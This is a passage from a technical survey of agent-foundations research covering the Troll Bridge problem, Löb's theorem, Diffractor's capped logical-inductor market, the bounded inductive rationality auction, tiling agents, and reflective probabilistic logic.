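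Bₙ would then be false even though PA had proved it. PA proves no falsehoods, so this proof can't appear on a day when the agent would cross deliberately. The Löbian argument fails at its third line, which goes from "the deductive process has published Bₙ" to "the agent expects about 0 from crossing". Without that line, PA can't establish that a proof of Bₙ would make Bₙ true, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply. Diffractor summarized the main idea for a reader by saying that the agent never sees a proof that the bridge explodes because it would disbelieve such a proof if it saw one.

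The cap alone does not achieve this. If the seller had the $1,000 and the enforcer had the $10, the seller could offer a thousand contracts, but the enforcer could buy only ten. The price would collapse, the agent would stay, and the third line would hold again.

### Keeping the enforcer rich

The enforcer also has to survive years of trading against pessimists who have no proof. Diffractor treats all the other traders as one opponent, the supertrader, and analyses the market as a game between the two. Each player's score is the largest number of shares it may trade. The enforcer's purchases must roughly equal the supertrader's sales, so the supertrader can exhaust the enforcer only if its score rises above the enforcer's.

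The supertrader loses money on this trade on average, because it sells contracts for at most 51 cents and pays out $1 on each of them whenever the agent crosses deliberately. If 1% of crossings are exploratory, a contract sold at 51 cents gains it 51 cents in those and loses it 49 cents in the rest, for an average loss of 48 cents. Diffractor also proves a lemma that limits the supertrader's score to a constant plus the money that the enforcer has already lost, so the supertrader can't use profits from other trades to build up money for an attack on the enforcer.

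If the enforcer starts with enough money, it should therefore be very likely to stay ahead forever. From some point on, the agent would then cross every day except when exploration makes it stay, and it would lose the bridge only in exploratory crossings. *Passing Troll Bridge* argues for this result, which depends on several assumptions.

- The enforcer must do nothing until the agent's expected utility for staying has settled permanently below 0.505. Such a day exists, because the market learns that staying pays 0.5, but a designer has to pick a day that is late enough.
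- The days on which the agent explores must look random to the traders, and Diffractor's calculation treats them as truly random.
- News about past crossings must not be biased towards explosions. If the deductive process quickly reported every explosion but delayed its reports of safe crossings, the enforcer could run out of money while most of its winnings were still unpaid. Letting the agent observe its utility at the end of each day avoids this.
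- Until the news arrives, a contract's value must be completely uncertain. Diffractor adopts this as a simplification that shouldn't change much.

The last step is a conjecture related to "gambler's ruin", a family of results showing that a gambler who keeps playing at bad odds eventually goes broke. Diffractor was extremely confident, but did not prove, that such a gambler will very probably never catch up with a much richer opponent.

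The conjecture is easy to check in a simple case. Suppose the supertrader has $10, the enforcer has $1,000, and the market settles every bet immediately. An explosion raises the supertrader's money by at most 51%, so it needs at least ten explosions to overtake the enforcer, even with no safe crossings in between. If 1% of crossings are exploratory, the probability that the next ten crossings all explode is 1 in 10²⁰. Safe crossings would set the supertrader back, and even counting sequences that include them, its chance of ever catching up is less than one in a billion billion. The general case is harder because news is delayed, which lets many bets stay open at the same time.

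### The price of ignoring a proof

The capped market is no longer a logical inductor, because some efficient traders can exploit it. Suppose that on day n, the price of some long-proved sentence is still 1/n² dollars too low. A trader that buys one share a day makes less than $1.65 in total, but one that buys n² shares on day n makes $1 every day without risk. The cap prevents traders inside the market from placing bets that grow this fast, so nothing forces the price to rise quickly enough to stop an outsider from profiting this way.

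Diffractor nevertheless argues that every theorem in the original paper on logical induction still holds, including the ones about an inductor's trust in its own future beliefs. To prove that an inductor has some good property, Garrabrant and colleagues usually describe a trader that would get rich if the property failed. Almost all of these traders keep their trades smaller than their wealth plus a constant, so they fit under the cap. For the few that don't, Diffractor indicates how to change them so that they trade at most one share a day. This is only an outline of the new proofs, but it is convincing because it names the lemmas on which the other results depend.

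These theorems mostly concern the market's eventual behavior, which the cap can delay a great deal. Suppose a stubborn trader with $1,000 keeps offering a proved sentence at 50 cents, and a trader with $10 knows about the proof. In the standard market, the price jumps almost to $1 on the day the proof appears. In the capped market, the small trader can buy only 10 shares on the first day, for a profit of $5. Its wealth grows by half each day, so it takes ten days to become the richer trader. If the stubborn trader offers the sentence at 99 cents instead, the small trader's wealth grows by only 1% a day, and catching up takes more than a year. The Löbian argument depended on the market closing that last one-cent gap, so the delay that gets the agent across the bridge also slows the correction of ordinary mistakes.

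Even the standard inductor doesn't guarantee how quickly prices converge. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay within a given distance of $1. With such a program, one could decide whether any sentence is provable by waiting until that day and checking the price, but no program can decide provability in general. This limit comes from the difficulty of knowing whether a proof will ever appear, whereas the cap adds a delay after the proof is public.

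The cap protects wealthy traders whether or not they are right. In the standard market, a trader who holds a proof of what taking the ten pays defeats the rich trader in Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem. Under the cap, the rich trader can outbid anyone who holds that proof, at least until exploration bankrupts it. Exploration has the opposite effect on the troll's bridge. If the designer had given the $1,000 to a trader that expected every crossing to end in an explosion, the agent would cross only when exploring, and each explosion would make that trader richer.

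So the modified agent succeeds only if its designer funds bets on the right belief. The enforcer buys contracts on one particular action in one particular problem, so it is not a general safeguard against bad proofs, and whoever writes it must already know that the agent should cross. Diffractor called the solution "horribly hacky" and expected the true one to drop exploration steps entirely. Demski later objected that it was unprincipled because it works by letting the agent disbelieve what it has proved. Still, the construction shows that an agent that learns from proofs need not eventually accept the Löbian argument. It can eventually believe each theorem and still cross, as long as a proof takes time to change its mind.

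## Choosing by auction among hypotheses with limited wealth

Diffractor's agent crosses the bridge because its designer backed the right belief with $1,000. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, by Caspar Oesterheld, Demski and Vincent Conitzer, describes an agent that gives money to every hypothesis on a long list. Which hypotheses stay rich depends on the rewards. The agent doesn't price logical sentences or calculate conditional expectations. In each round it takes one of the available options and gets a reward between 0 and 1. It never asks what reward the other options would have given, which is the question that caused the trouble in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*. The theory doesn't assume that this question has an answer.

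### Promises, estimates and tests

In this theory, a hypothesis is a program that outputs a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it in each round. The agent also estimates the reward it is about to get, and it rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promised reward exceeds this estimate. The agent tests a hypothesis by taking its recommended option.

Write e_t for the agent's estimate in round t, r_t for its reward, and p_t for the promise of a hypothesis h. A boundedly rational inductive agent must meet two requirements, the second of them for every hypothesis on its list:

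```
no overestimation:  for every ε > 0, from some round T onwards,
                    (1/T) · Σ_{t≤T} (e_t - r_t)  ≤  ε

coverage of h:      p_t > e_t in only finitely many rounds t,  or
                    Σ_{t∈M, t≤T} (r_t - p_t)  →  -∞
```

Here M is a set of rounds in which the agent tests h, and T in the last line runs through the rounds in which the agent rejects h. In words, the agent's estimates must not exceed its rewards on average in the long run. If the agent keeps rejecting a hypothesis, it must have tested that hypothesis repeatedly and found that the total shortfall grows without limit.

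An agent can meet either requirement alone and still choose foolishly. One that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no promise can be higher. To meet both requirements, an agent must raise its estimate to the highest promise that reliably holds and earn rewards that match it.

A simpler theory would drop the promises and follow whichever hypothesis had earned the most per test. Oesterheld and colleagues explain why this fails, using the example of an agent that is offered a set of numbers in each round and gets the number it picks. One hypothesis always recommends the largest number. Another recommends the smallest number above 1/2, if there is one. The second hypothesis is worse, but it looks better if the agent happens to test the first mostly in rounds where every number is low. Promises correct for this because the first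 hypothesis can promise exactly the largest number on offer and never fall short.

### Running the auction

To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues build one using an auction. Each hypothesis has some virtual money and bids the reward it promises, or all its money if that is less. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the winning bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and collects the actual reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, which for the ith hypothesis in round n might be 1/(n·i²).

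```
bid      =  min(promise, wealth)
winner:     wealth := wealth - bid + reward + allowance
others:     wealth := wealth + allowance
```

In a version of the five-and-ten problem, taking the five gives a reward of 0.5 and taking the ten gives a reward of 1. The list has three hypotheses. The boaster recommends the five and promises 1. The ten-taker recommends the ten and promises 1. The five-taker recommends the five and promises 0.5. All three start with no wealth, and ties go to the earlier one on the list.

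The boaster wins the opening round with a bid of 0 and has 1.5 after its reward and first allowance. It then bids 1 in each of the next four rounds and gets back only 0.5 each time. By round 7 it has 0.667 left, and the ten-taker has saved 0.613 from its allowance.

| Round | Boaster bids | Ten-taker bids | Five-taker bids | Agent takes | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.667 | 0.613 | 0.272 | the five | 0.5 |
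| 8 | 0.643 | 0.648 | 0.288 | the ten | 1 |
| 9 | 0.768 | 1 | 0.302 | the ten | 1 |

In round 7 the boaster pays 0.667 and receives 0.5 plus an allowance of 1/7, which leaves it with 0.643. The ten-taker narrowly wins round 8. It pays 0.648 and receives 1 plus an allowance of 1/32, which leaves it with 1.031. From then on it can always afford its full promise of 1, because it gets back 1 whenever it pays 1.

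The boaster keeps receiving its allowance. Whenever it has saved 1, it ties with the ten-taker, wins the tie and loses another 0.5. This happens in rounds 12 and 19, then less and less often as the allowance shrinks. The boaster decides about 30 of the first million rounds.

The auction meets both requirements. No hypothesis can go into debt, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance. With an endless list of hypotheses, the total allowance is about 1.64/n in round n, or 12.3 over the first thousand rounds, so the average estimate over those rounds is at most about 0.012 above the average reward. Each hypothesis still receives an unlimited allowance in the long run, so if the agent keeps rejecting one for lack of money, that hypothesis must have lost an unlimited amount in the rounds it won, which are the rounds that test it.

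This also solves the problem of the rich trader that kept Garrabrant's agent taking the five. That trader could bet against the ten for free, but the auction doesn't allow bets against an option. A rich hypothesis can stop the agent from taking the ten only by outbidding the ten-taker, paying about 1 in every round for a reward of 0.5.

### An offer that depends on the choice

The theory's main test case is the Simplified Adversarial Offer. The agent chooses between a certain 1/2 and a gamble that pays 1 if the agent's program takes the 1/2 on this same problem, and 0 otherwise.

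Suppose the agent chooses without randomness and is logically omniscient, meaning that it knows every logical truth. It then knows what its own program will do. If it knows it will take the 1/2, it knows the gamble is worth 1, so it takes the gamble. If it knows it will take the gamble, it knows the gamble is worth 0, so it takes the 1/2. Either way, it does something other than what it knew it would do, so no agent can both know all this and choose the better option.

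A boundedly rational inductive agent has no such difficulty. One hypothesis recommends the certain 1/2 and promises a reward of 1/2. Every test yields exactly the promised reward, so the hypothesis's record can't fall without limit, and the agent may reject it only finitely many times. From some round on, the agent's estimate is therefore at least 1/2. Since the agent doesn't overestimate, its average reward must also reach 1/2. The gamble pays 0 whenever the agent takes it, so the agent must take the certain 1/2 in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The gamble "would have paid 1" in those rounds, but no hypothesis is ever credited with that reward.

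The contradiction could return if a hypothesis on the list could compute the agent's choice in advance. The hypothesis could then recommend a different option and promise 1. The agent would keep rejecting it and could never test it, because testing it would require taking an option the agent doesn't take. Oesterheld and colleagues use this argument to prove that the agent must be harder to compute than the hypotheses it covers, as long as it keeps facing real choices with an estimate below 1.

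The auction can add very little computing time. If every hypothesis runs in time proportional to g(t), the auction needs at most about g(t)·q(t), where q is a function that grows as slowly as the designer likes. It stays this fast by admitting hypotheses gradually, so that only a few are active at any time. A logical inductor is far slower. Oesterheld told Filan (2023) in an interview that this is because its market must search for prices that balance all the traders' orders, whereas the auction only has to find the highest bid.

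### A guarantee for safe options

The same reasoning gives a general theorem. Suppose that in each round an efficient program can pick an option and calculate a number L such that the agent gets at least L whenever it takes that option. Then the agent's long-run average reward is at least the average of L. The proof uses the hypothesis that recommends this option and promises L. This hypothesis always delivers at least what it promises when tested, so the agent can reject it only finitely many times.

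In the five-and-ten problem, taking the ten always gives a reward of 1, so L is 1. The agent's average reward must therefore approach 1, and the share of rounds in which it takes the five must approach zero. A spurious proof that the ten gives no reward can't prevent this, because any hypotheses that search for proofs and rely on this one can at most fail to recommend the ten.

The theorem's condition, "whenever the agent takes that option, it gets at least L", is the same weak "if ... then" that trapped the proof-based agent, but it does not trap this agent in the Simplified Adversarial Offer. If the agent gave up the gamble for good after some round, it would be vacuously true from then on that the gamble paid 1 whenever the agent took it. The theorem would then guarantee an average reward of 1, which is impossible, so the agent never gives up the gamble completely. The coverage requirement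 forces it to take the gamble now and then, which makes the conditional false.

### Crossing the troll's bridge

Oesterheld and colleagues don't discuss the problem from *Troll Bridge*, so applying their theory to it is this report's own analysis. In the version used here, the agent faces the bridge in every round and gets a reward of 0.5 for staying, 1 for crossing safely and 0 if there is an explosion.

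If the troll blows up the bridge only when PA is inconsistent, every crossing yields a reward of 1, including test crossings. The theorem then applies with L = 1, so the agent crosses in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The theorem requires only that the guarantee of 1 be true, so the agent doesn't have to prove that PA is consistent. The Löbian argument needs the step that if PA proves crossing is bad, the agent crosses only for a bad reason. That step fails here because a hypothesis that promises 1 for crossing keeps bidding whatever PA proves, and it doesn't run out of money as long as the bridge holds.

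This result bears on the dispute over whether evidential reasoning keeps agents off the bridge. Oesterheld (2018) showed in *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory* that an agent that learns this way ends up following evidential decision theory. Boundedly rational inductive agents generally follow it too, for example by taking only one box in Newcomb's problem. The probabilistic agent in *Troll Bridge* also treated its action as evidence, but it used a proof to determine what the action was evidence of. The auction agent relies on its record of rewards instead, so treating actions as evidence isn't enough to produce the mistake.

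A troll that punishes tests is harder to deal with. Every round of the auction tests the winner, so a definition must specify which tests the troll punishes. A natural choice is for the troll to blow up the bridge if the winner promises more than the wealth it has, since the agent is then following a hypothesis that the agent itself rejects. Crossing no longer yields 1 every time, so the theorem guarantees only the 0.5 from staying.

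Suppose the first hypothesis on the list promises 0.5 for staying and the second promises 1 for crossing. The second saves its allowance and wins round 5 with a bid of 0.521. It had promised 1, so the bridge explodes and the hypothesis loses what it paid. It wins again in round 34 and around round 250, with the same result. It never saves as much as 1, because it bids as soon as it has enough to win. The agent's average reward approaches 0.5.

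If the second hypothesis waits until round 32 to promise anything, it will have saved slightly more than 1 and can back its promise in full. The bridge then holds, the hypothesis gets its money back, and the agent crosses in every later round. With a longer list of hypotheses, the outcome may depend on their order and on how the agent breaks ties, so waiting does not guarantee that the agent will cross. Because the agent's failure depends on what it starts with, this troll doesn't pass Demski's tests for a genuine Troll Bridge problem.

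### Why the theory does not require randomness

Most research on learning from a list of advisers uses a different standard, regret, which is what the best adviser's recommendations would have earned minus what the agent earned. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that chooses without randomness can't keep its regret low, because the option it rejects always looks better afterwards. An agent can keep its regret low if it chooses by tossing a coin that the environment can't predict.

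Oesterheld and colleagues accept that almost any artificial agent could randomize in this way, since an adversary would need its exact machine state as well as its code to predict it, but they find it odd for a theory of learning to depend on that. Their stronger objection is that minimizing regret can mean minimizing reward. In their version of Newcomb's problem, an agent takes option A with probability p. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. An agent that always takes A gets 3/4 but has a regret of 1/4, because B would have paid 1. An agent that always takes B gets only 1/4 but has no regret, because the two options pay the same when p = 0. The second agent therefore does better by the regret standard. The auction agent doesn't randomize, so p is 1 whenever it takes A, and the theorem guarantees it an average reward of at least 3/4.

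Random exploration tends to destroy cooperation, so doing without it can also help preserve cooperation. In a prisoner's dilemma between two exact copies of an auction agent, a hypothesis that recommends defecting can win in one auction only when its twin wins in the other. Both then get the poor payoff for mutual defection, so the agents learn to cooperate. This cooperation is fragile, because hypotheses that can act independently of the other auction can profit by defecting. Oesterheld told Filan in the interview that agents with fairly simple hypotheses generally learned to defect in his experiments.

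### Slow learning and endless tests

All these guarantees concern the long run, which can be very long, and a designer can shorten the wait for good hypotheses only by letting bad ones decide more rounds. Suppose the only hypothesis that recommends the ten is tenth on the list, and an honest one near the top bids 0.5 for the five. With an allowance of 1/(n·i²), the tenth hypothesis needs about 3 × 10²¹ rounds to save more than 0.5. An allowance of 1/(√n·i²) also satisfies the theory's conditions and cuts the wait to about 660 rounds, but it would let the boaster in the earlier example decide about 4,000 of the first million rounds instead of about 30.

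The auction agent never stops testing hypotheses unless the estimate reaches 1. A logical inductor can test a new trader at almost no risk by giving it a tiny stake. The auction agent can test a hypothesis only by doing what it recommends, so, as Oesterheld acknowledged, it will occasionally follow a disastrous one. The auction agent is no safer than an agent with forced exploration if some action is irreversible.

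The theory is also myopic. Its agent cares only about the reward in the current round, so it will take a box with a high reward today even if this lowers its rewards for the next thousand rounds. Oesterheld suggested paying the winner of each auction a stream of later rewards, with distant ones counting for less, but hadn't analyzed this in detail. A hypothesis with a good hundred-step plan would have to bid less, because a worse hypothesis might outbid it halfway through. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) develops a separate theory of agents that are part of their environment and make sequences of decisions. These agents choose by the probability of what they will observe given each action, so they rely on the conditional expectations that the auction avoids.

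The auction agent's estimates don't work well as beliefs. If in every round it must name the highest price it would pay for a ticket worth $1 if a fair coin lands heads, it learns to say 50 cents in nearly every round. But Oesterheld pointed out that it will also give every other answer infinitely often, because some hypothesis recommends each one. The two requirements also don't ensure that its prices for a statement and for its negation add up to $1. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of the theory could give the agent the coherent probabilities of a logical inductor.

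## Trusting one's own reasoning only probabilistically

Unlike the auction agent, an agent that can rewrite its code or build another agent to continue its work has to assess whether its own reasoning is sound, because it must judge decisions that nobody has made yet. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Marcello Herreshoff studied such agents in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). A design "tiles" if an agent that has it chooses to keep it, so that the design repeats like a tile from one version of the agent to the next. Löb's theorem causes trouble here too, but by stopping the agent from approving a good successor rather than by leading it into a bad action.

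### The Löbian obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's agent has a goal, G, and takes an action only if it can prove that the action achieves G. Suppose it reasons in PA and is thinking of building a successor that follows the same rule, also in PA. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, and a successor that predictable would be little help anyway. But it knows the successor's rule, so it might argue as follows:

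1. If the successor takes an action b, then PA proves "b → G".
2. If PA proves "b → G", then "b → G" is true.
3. So whatever action the successor takes achieves G.

Line 1 follows from the successor's code. Line 2 has the form □A → A, and by Löb's theorem PA proves it only if PA also proves "b → G". The agent would therefore need a separate proof for every action the successor might take, which is the work it was trying to delegate. This problem is called the Löbian obstacle. A consistent system of this kind can't prove that everything it proves is true, so an agent that demands proof can't approve a successor with the same logic or even its own future decisions.

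The agent could approve a successor with a weaker logic, but then each generation would be weaker than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found an endless sequence of theories in which each proves that the next is sound. Fallenstein points out in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* that these theories are consistent but not sound, so they prove some falsehoods. Fallenstein and Christiano's alternative sequence contains only sound theories, but each proves only that the next is consistent, which is a weaker guarantee because a consistent theory can still prove falsehoods.

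Demanding proof does have one advantage, which Fallenstein explains in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*. The agent needs a proof only about the action it takes. The first half of "b → G" is then true, so the implication can't hold merely because the agent did something else. If G is "the payoff is at least 7", no spurious proof can make the agent take the five. The advantage disappears once the agent compares actions. Suppose it takes the ten by default and switches only if it proves that another action pays more. It can then prove that the ten pays 1 and take the five, which makes the proved statement true only because the agent didn't take the ten.

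### Probabilities that refer to themselves

The logician Alfred Tarski showed that a sufficiently expressive language can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express the liar sentence, "this sentence is not true". In *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* (2013), Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász proposed relaxing the demand for certainty by letting the language refer to its sentences' probabilities instead. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) called the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

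Let P(X) be the probability that the agent gives to the sentence X. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* explains what makes P coherent: there must be some way of weighting models so that P(X) is the total weight of the models in which X is true. A coherent P that accepts PA's axioms gives probability one to everything PA proves. Now add a symbol, Pr, to the language so that sentences can mention the agent's probabilities. Coherence alone doesn't make Pr match P. An agent could give X probability one and still be certain that Pr(X) is not one. The reflection principle rules this out by requiring, for every sentence X and all fractions a and b:

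```
if  a < P(X) < b,   then   P( a < Pr(X) < b ) = 1
```

An agent that gives X a probability of 0.7 is certain that Pr(X) lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001, but it needn't be certain that Pr(X) is exactly 0.7.

This small freedom avoids the liar paradox. Let L be the sentence "Pr(L) < 0.5". If P(L) were 0.6, the agent would be certain that Pr(L) is above 0.5, and therefore that L is false, so P(L) would have to be 0. If P(L) were 0.4, the agent would be certain that L is true, so P(L) would have to be 1. Every other value except 0.5 fails in the same way. At 0.5 there is no contradiction, because every open interval around 0.5 contains numbers on both sides of it, and the principle lets the agent be unsure which side Pr(L) is on. The agent can therefore give L a probability of 0.5. If it knew that Pr(L) was exactly 0.5, it would be certain that L was false,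 and P(L) would again have to be 0.

The proof that such a P exists uses a fixed point, which is a point that a function sends to itself:

1. Take the set of all coherent probability assignments for the extended language that give PA's axioms probability one.
2. For each assignment Q in the set, list every true statement of the form "Q(X) lies between a and b", and write it in the language with Pr in place of Q.
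3. Match Q with all the assignments in the set that give every statement on this list probability one. There is always at least one, because one can take a model of PA and interpret Pr in it as Q.
4. Kakutani's theorem, a result from topology, guarantees that some assignment is matched with itself. That assignment satisfies the reflection principle.

Kakutani's theorem requires the matching to hold in the limit, and the open intervals make this possible. If a sequence of assignments approaches Q, and Q(X) lies strictly between a and b, then later assignments in the sequence also give X a probability between a and b, so the statements about this interval carry over to the limit. This would fail for exact values, since 0.49, 0.499 and so on approach 0.5 without reaching it.

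This agent respects logic completely, giving probability one to every theorem. The looseness is in its beliefs about its own probabilities, which differ from the actual probabilities by less than any positive fraction.

Even so, the gap changes what self-reference can force the agent to do. Suppose an agent takes the five if PA proves that it will, and otherwise takes the ten. By Löb's theorem, it takes the five. If the rule is instead "take the five if Pr gives more than 50% to my taking it", an agent certain that it will take the five does so, and one certain that it won't takes the ten. Both beliefs satisfy the reflection principle, so the bad choice is still possible but no longer forced. *Meditations on Löb’s theorem and probabilistic logic* grew out of an attempt to analyze sentences of this kind ("this sentence is probably true") with a probabilistic version of Löb's theorem.

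Other theories of self-referential probability loosen different rules. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (2022) starts from a paradox that arises from combining the rule that whatever counts as true is so with the rule that whatever one can prove counts as true. Some theories give up the first rule and others the second. *How to express self-referential probability* instead allows a sentence to have no exact probability, so one may be able to say only that its probability lies somewhere from 0 to 1.

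### Limits of the reflection principle

Christiano and colleagues' agent satisfies the reflection principle but can't believe that it does. Suppose it were certain that Pr is coherent and satisfies the principle. Let M be the sentence "Pr(M) < 1". The agent could reason that if Pr(M) were below 1, the principle would require Pr to give probability one to "Pr(M) < 1". Since that sentence is M, Pr(M) would be 1, which is a contradiction. The agent would therefore be certain that Pr(M) is 1 and that M is false. But then P(M) would be 0, so the reflection principle would make the agent certain that Pr(M) is below 0.5, contradicting its certainty that Pr(M) is 1.

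*Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* proves the stronger result that the agent can't give any positive probability to the combination of Pr's coherence and the general principle. The work behind the post had aimed at an agent that gave its own reflection principle some probability and then became more confident by repeatedly conditioning on it. That plan can't work if the starting probability has to be zero. So part of the Löbian obstacle survives, since the agent can be right about each of its beliefs but can't endorse the general rule that makes it right.

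The infinitesimal gap also affects what the agent believes about numbers. P(M) is 1, because if it were lower, the agent would be certain of M, which is a contradiction. So the agent is certain that Pr(M) is below 1 but above 0.9, above 0.99, and so on. No ordinary number below 1 is that close to 1. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* uses this to prove that every coherent, reflective P gives probability zero to the ordinary natural numbers and puts all its weight on nonstandard models. The proof uses a rule called countable additivity to combine infinitely many certainties into one. Without that rule, a version of the principle can hold with standard models only.

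A chicken rule that fires at probability zero has the same difficulty. Suppose an action looks bad on its merits, so the agent takes it only if Pr gives it probability zero. If P gave the action a positive probability, the agent would be certain that the rule did not apply and that it would not take the action. P must therefore give the action probability zero. But the agent is also certain that Pr gives it a probability above zero, because any chance of the rule firing would give the action a positive probability. The agent therefore sees the action's probability as infinitesimal, while P is exactly zero and the expectation conditional on the action is still undefined. A rule that fires below 1% avoids this, because the action's probability is then exactly 1%, by the argument about L.

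### Postponing a task forever

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe a dilemma for agents that create successors. In their model, simple designs either run into the Löbian obstacle or trust their successors so much that they can put off an important task forever. They call the second failure the procrastination paradox.

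In one thought experiment, each agent in an endless line has a chance to press a button, and the only goal is that somebody eventually presses it. An agent that trusts its successor can argue that the successor will act only in a way that ensures a press, so there is no need to press the button now. If every later agent argues the same way, nobody ever presses it.

Fallenstein showed in *Procrastination in probabilistic logic*, a report mentioned in MIRI's *New paper* (2014), that the probabilistic logic does not prevent this. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* gives a similar proof for an imaginary oracle, derived from that logic, that answers questions about programs that consult it. Each agent must press the button unless it is certain that a later agent will, in which case it may press or not.

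1. Suppose the probability that agent i or a later agent presses the button is below one.
2. The probability that a later agent presses it is then also below one.
3. So agent i must press the button, which brings the probability in line 1 up to one. This is a contradiction.
4. So every agent is certain that somebody from its own position onwards will press the button, and no agent is required to press it.

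Every agent can therefore be certain, without contradiction, that a press will happen even if none ever does. This belief is also coherent in the probabilistic logic, because nonstandard models can contain a press at a step later than every ordinary step.

Some readers doubted that a paradox about an infinite future matters in practice. If there is a last agent, it has no successor to trust and must press the button. For the infinite case, Fallenstein suggested making very late actions matter very little. For example, if each step of delay cuts the value of a press by 10%, pressing now gives 1 and waiting gives at most 0.9, however certain a later press is. The paradox is still an objection to self-trust as a general safeguard. In the five-and-ten problem, a proof misled the agent, but here agents that trust one another can fail even though each knows what it would take to succeed.

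### What a logical inductor learns to trust

A logical inductor is a computable relative of Christiano and colleagues' P, and it learns to trust its later beliefs. Garrabrant and colleagues prove this for any later day m that one can calculate from the current day n. Leaving out some technical conditions, their result is:

```
P_n( X | P_m(X) > p )  ≳  p
```

P_n(X) is the price of X on day n, and ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to zero as n grows". Suppose X is about the output of a long computation and costs 50 cents today. If the market learned that X would cost more than 90 cents next year, it would have to raise today's price to about 90 cents or more. Otherwise a trader could buy X whenever its later price was going to be above 90 cents, and sell it at a profit when that day came. (The trader can arrange this with contracts that are void if the later price turns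 out lower.)

In the full theorem, the condition "above p" takes effect gradually as the later price passes p, which serves the same purpose as the open intervals in the reflection principle. An inductor also learns to predict its current prices with increasing accuracy. For any length limit that a program can calculate from the day, it becomes confident that PA has no proof of a contradiction within that limit.

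These results give an inductor much of the self-trust that the Löbian obstacle rules out for an agent that demands proof. It can expect its future beliefs to be reliable without knowing what they will be. But the theorems concern predictions, and trusting a later prediction is different from trusting a later decision. They also don't protect the inductor from the Löbian argument about the troll's bridge. That argument doesn't depend on the later beliefs being inaccurate, and once the agent no longer crosses on purpose, its belief that crossing leads to an explosion is accurate.

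### Acting on proofs with 99.9% probability

A simpler way to loosen an agent's logic is to have it treat proofs as slightly unreliable, so that a proof makes it only 99.9% sure of the conclusion. This breaks Löb's theorem if we replace "PA proves X" with "the agent is at least 99.9% sure of X". The theorem's proof infers belief in A from belief in "if Y, then A" and belief in Y. An agent that is 99.9% sure of each premise may be only 99.8% sure of A, which is below the threshold.

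In the traps described so far, however, □ stands for provability in PA, and PA's rules for □ remain exact no matter how much the agent doubts its proofs. The agent's doubt can still stop it from acting on what PA proves, and whether it does depends on the stakes.

At the troll's bridge, a safe crossing gives the probabilistic agent 10, an explosion gives −10 and staying gives 0. Suppose a proof that crossing is bad makes the agent 99.9% sure of an explosion if it crosses. It then expects 0.001 × 10 − 0.999 × 10 = −9.98 from crossing, so it stays unless the chicken rule applies. The Löbian argument therefore still proves B, the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", despite the agent's 0.1% doubt.

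The result changes if an explosion loses only 0.000001, as in Demski's milder version of the problem. The agent then expects about 0.01 from crossing, so it crosses despite the proof, and the bridge holds. PA can no longer show that a proof of the bad outcome would make it true, so the Löbian argument fails. In general, if a safe crossing gains g and an explosion loses l, the doubt helps only when the agent's confidence in the proof is below g/(g + l). If g and l are equal, the agent must be less than 50% sure of something it has proved. The threshold is also 50% in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that is 99.9% sure that the ten pays nothing, and otherwise expects 10, values it at one cent and takes the five.

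The agent could instead believe its proofs fully but decide at random whether to use them. In 99.9% of rounds it acts on them, and in the rest it ignores all proofs and crosses because crossing looks worthwhile. If the troll accepts this as a good reason, the bridge sometimes holds. B is false in those rounds, so PA can't prove it for every round.

But a weaker form of the argument still holds if the agent sees the result of the coin flip before it chooses. The argument then applies as before to the 99.9% of rounds in which the flip requires the agent to use proofs. In those rounds the agent stays, so it averages 0.01 when it could have had 10.

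The argument fails if the coin is hidden from the agent's reasoning and only overrides its choice afterwards. But the proposal then becomes a form of exploration, and a troll that counts overrides as a bad reason to cross defeats it as it does other forms of exploration.

### Tiling for agents that maximize expected utility

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) return to Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's original question of whether an agent would want to change its successor. They credit Armstrong with noticing in 2013 that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically, but add that he did not prove that any such agent tiles. They sketch tiling proofs for two versions of updateless decision theory.

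In one version, the agent chooses a whole policy at once. The proof is short if only outward behavior affects the payoff, because any policy that involves rewriting the agent has an equally good counterpart that behaves the same way without the rewriting. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent never has to trust another decision-maker. They hold that a useful result should allow for a successor whose actions the agent can't predict, a requirement they call the Vingean Principle.

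The other version chooses one action at a time, so it has to predict its own other choices and can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button twice, knowing which attempt it is on but not what it pressed before. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it expects to press red on the other attempt, red is the better choice now, even though it would choose to rewrite its other self to press green if it could. The theorem therefore has to assume that such problems don't arise.

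In the main proof, a rewrite can change only one other choice and can't force further rewrites. The argument compares a rewrite with the best ordinary action:

1. Rewriting the other self to take action b is worth the same as only pretending to do so when the other self was going to take b anyway. This is an assumption about fairness.
2. That is worth no more than the best possible pair of actions, one for each self.
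3. The agent expects at least as much from taking its half of the best pair and leaving the other half to whatever calculation finds it. Demski and colleagues call this assumption "Faith in Joint Argmax".
4. The agent is certain that its other self's own best choice is the other half of the pair. This assumption rules out problems like the two buttons.
5. The agent is certain that its other self does choose what it thinks best, so leaving it alone already has this value.

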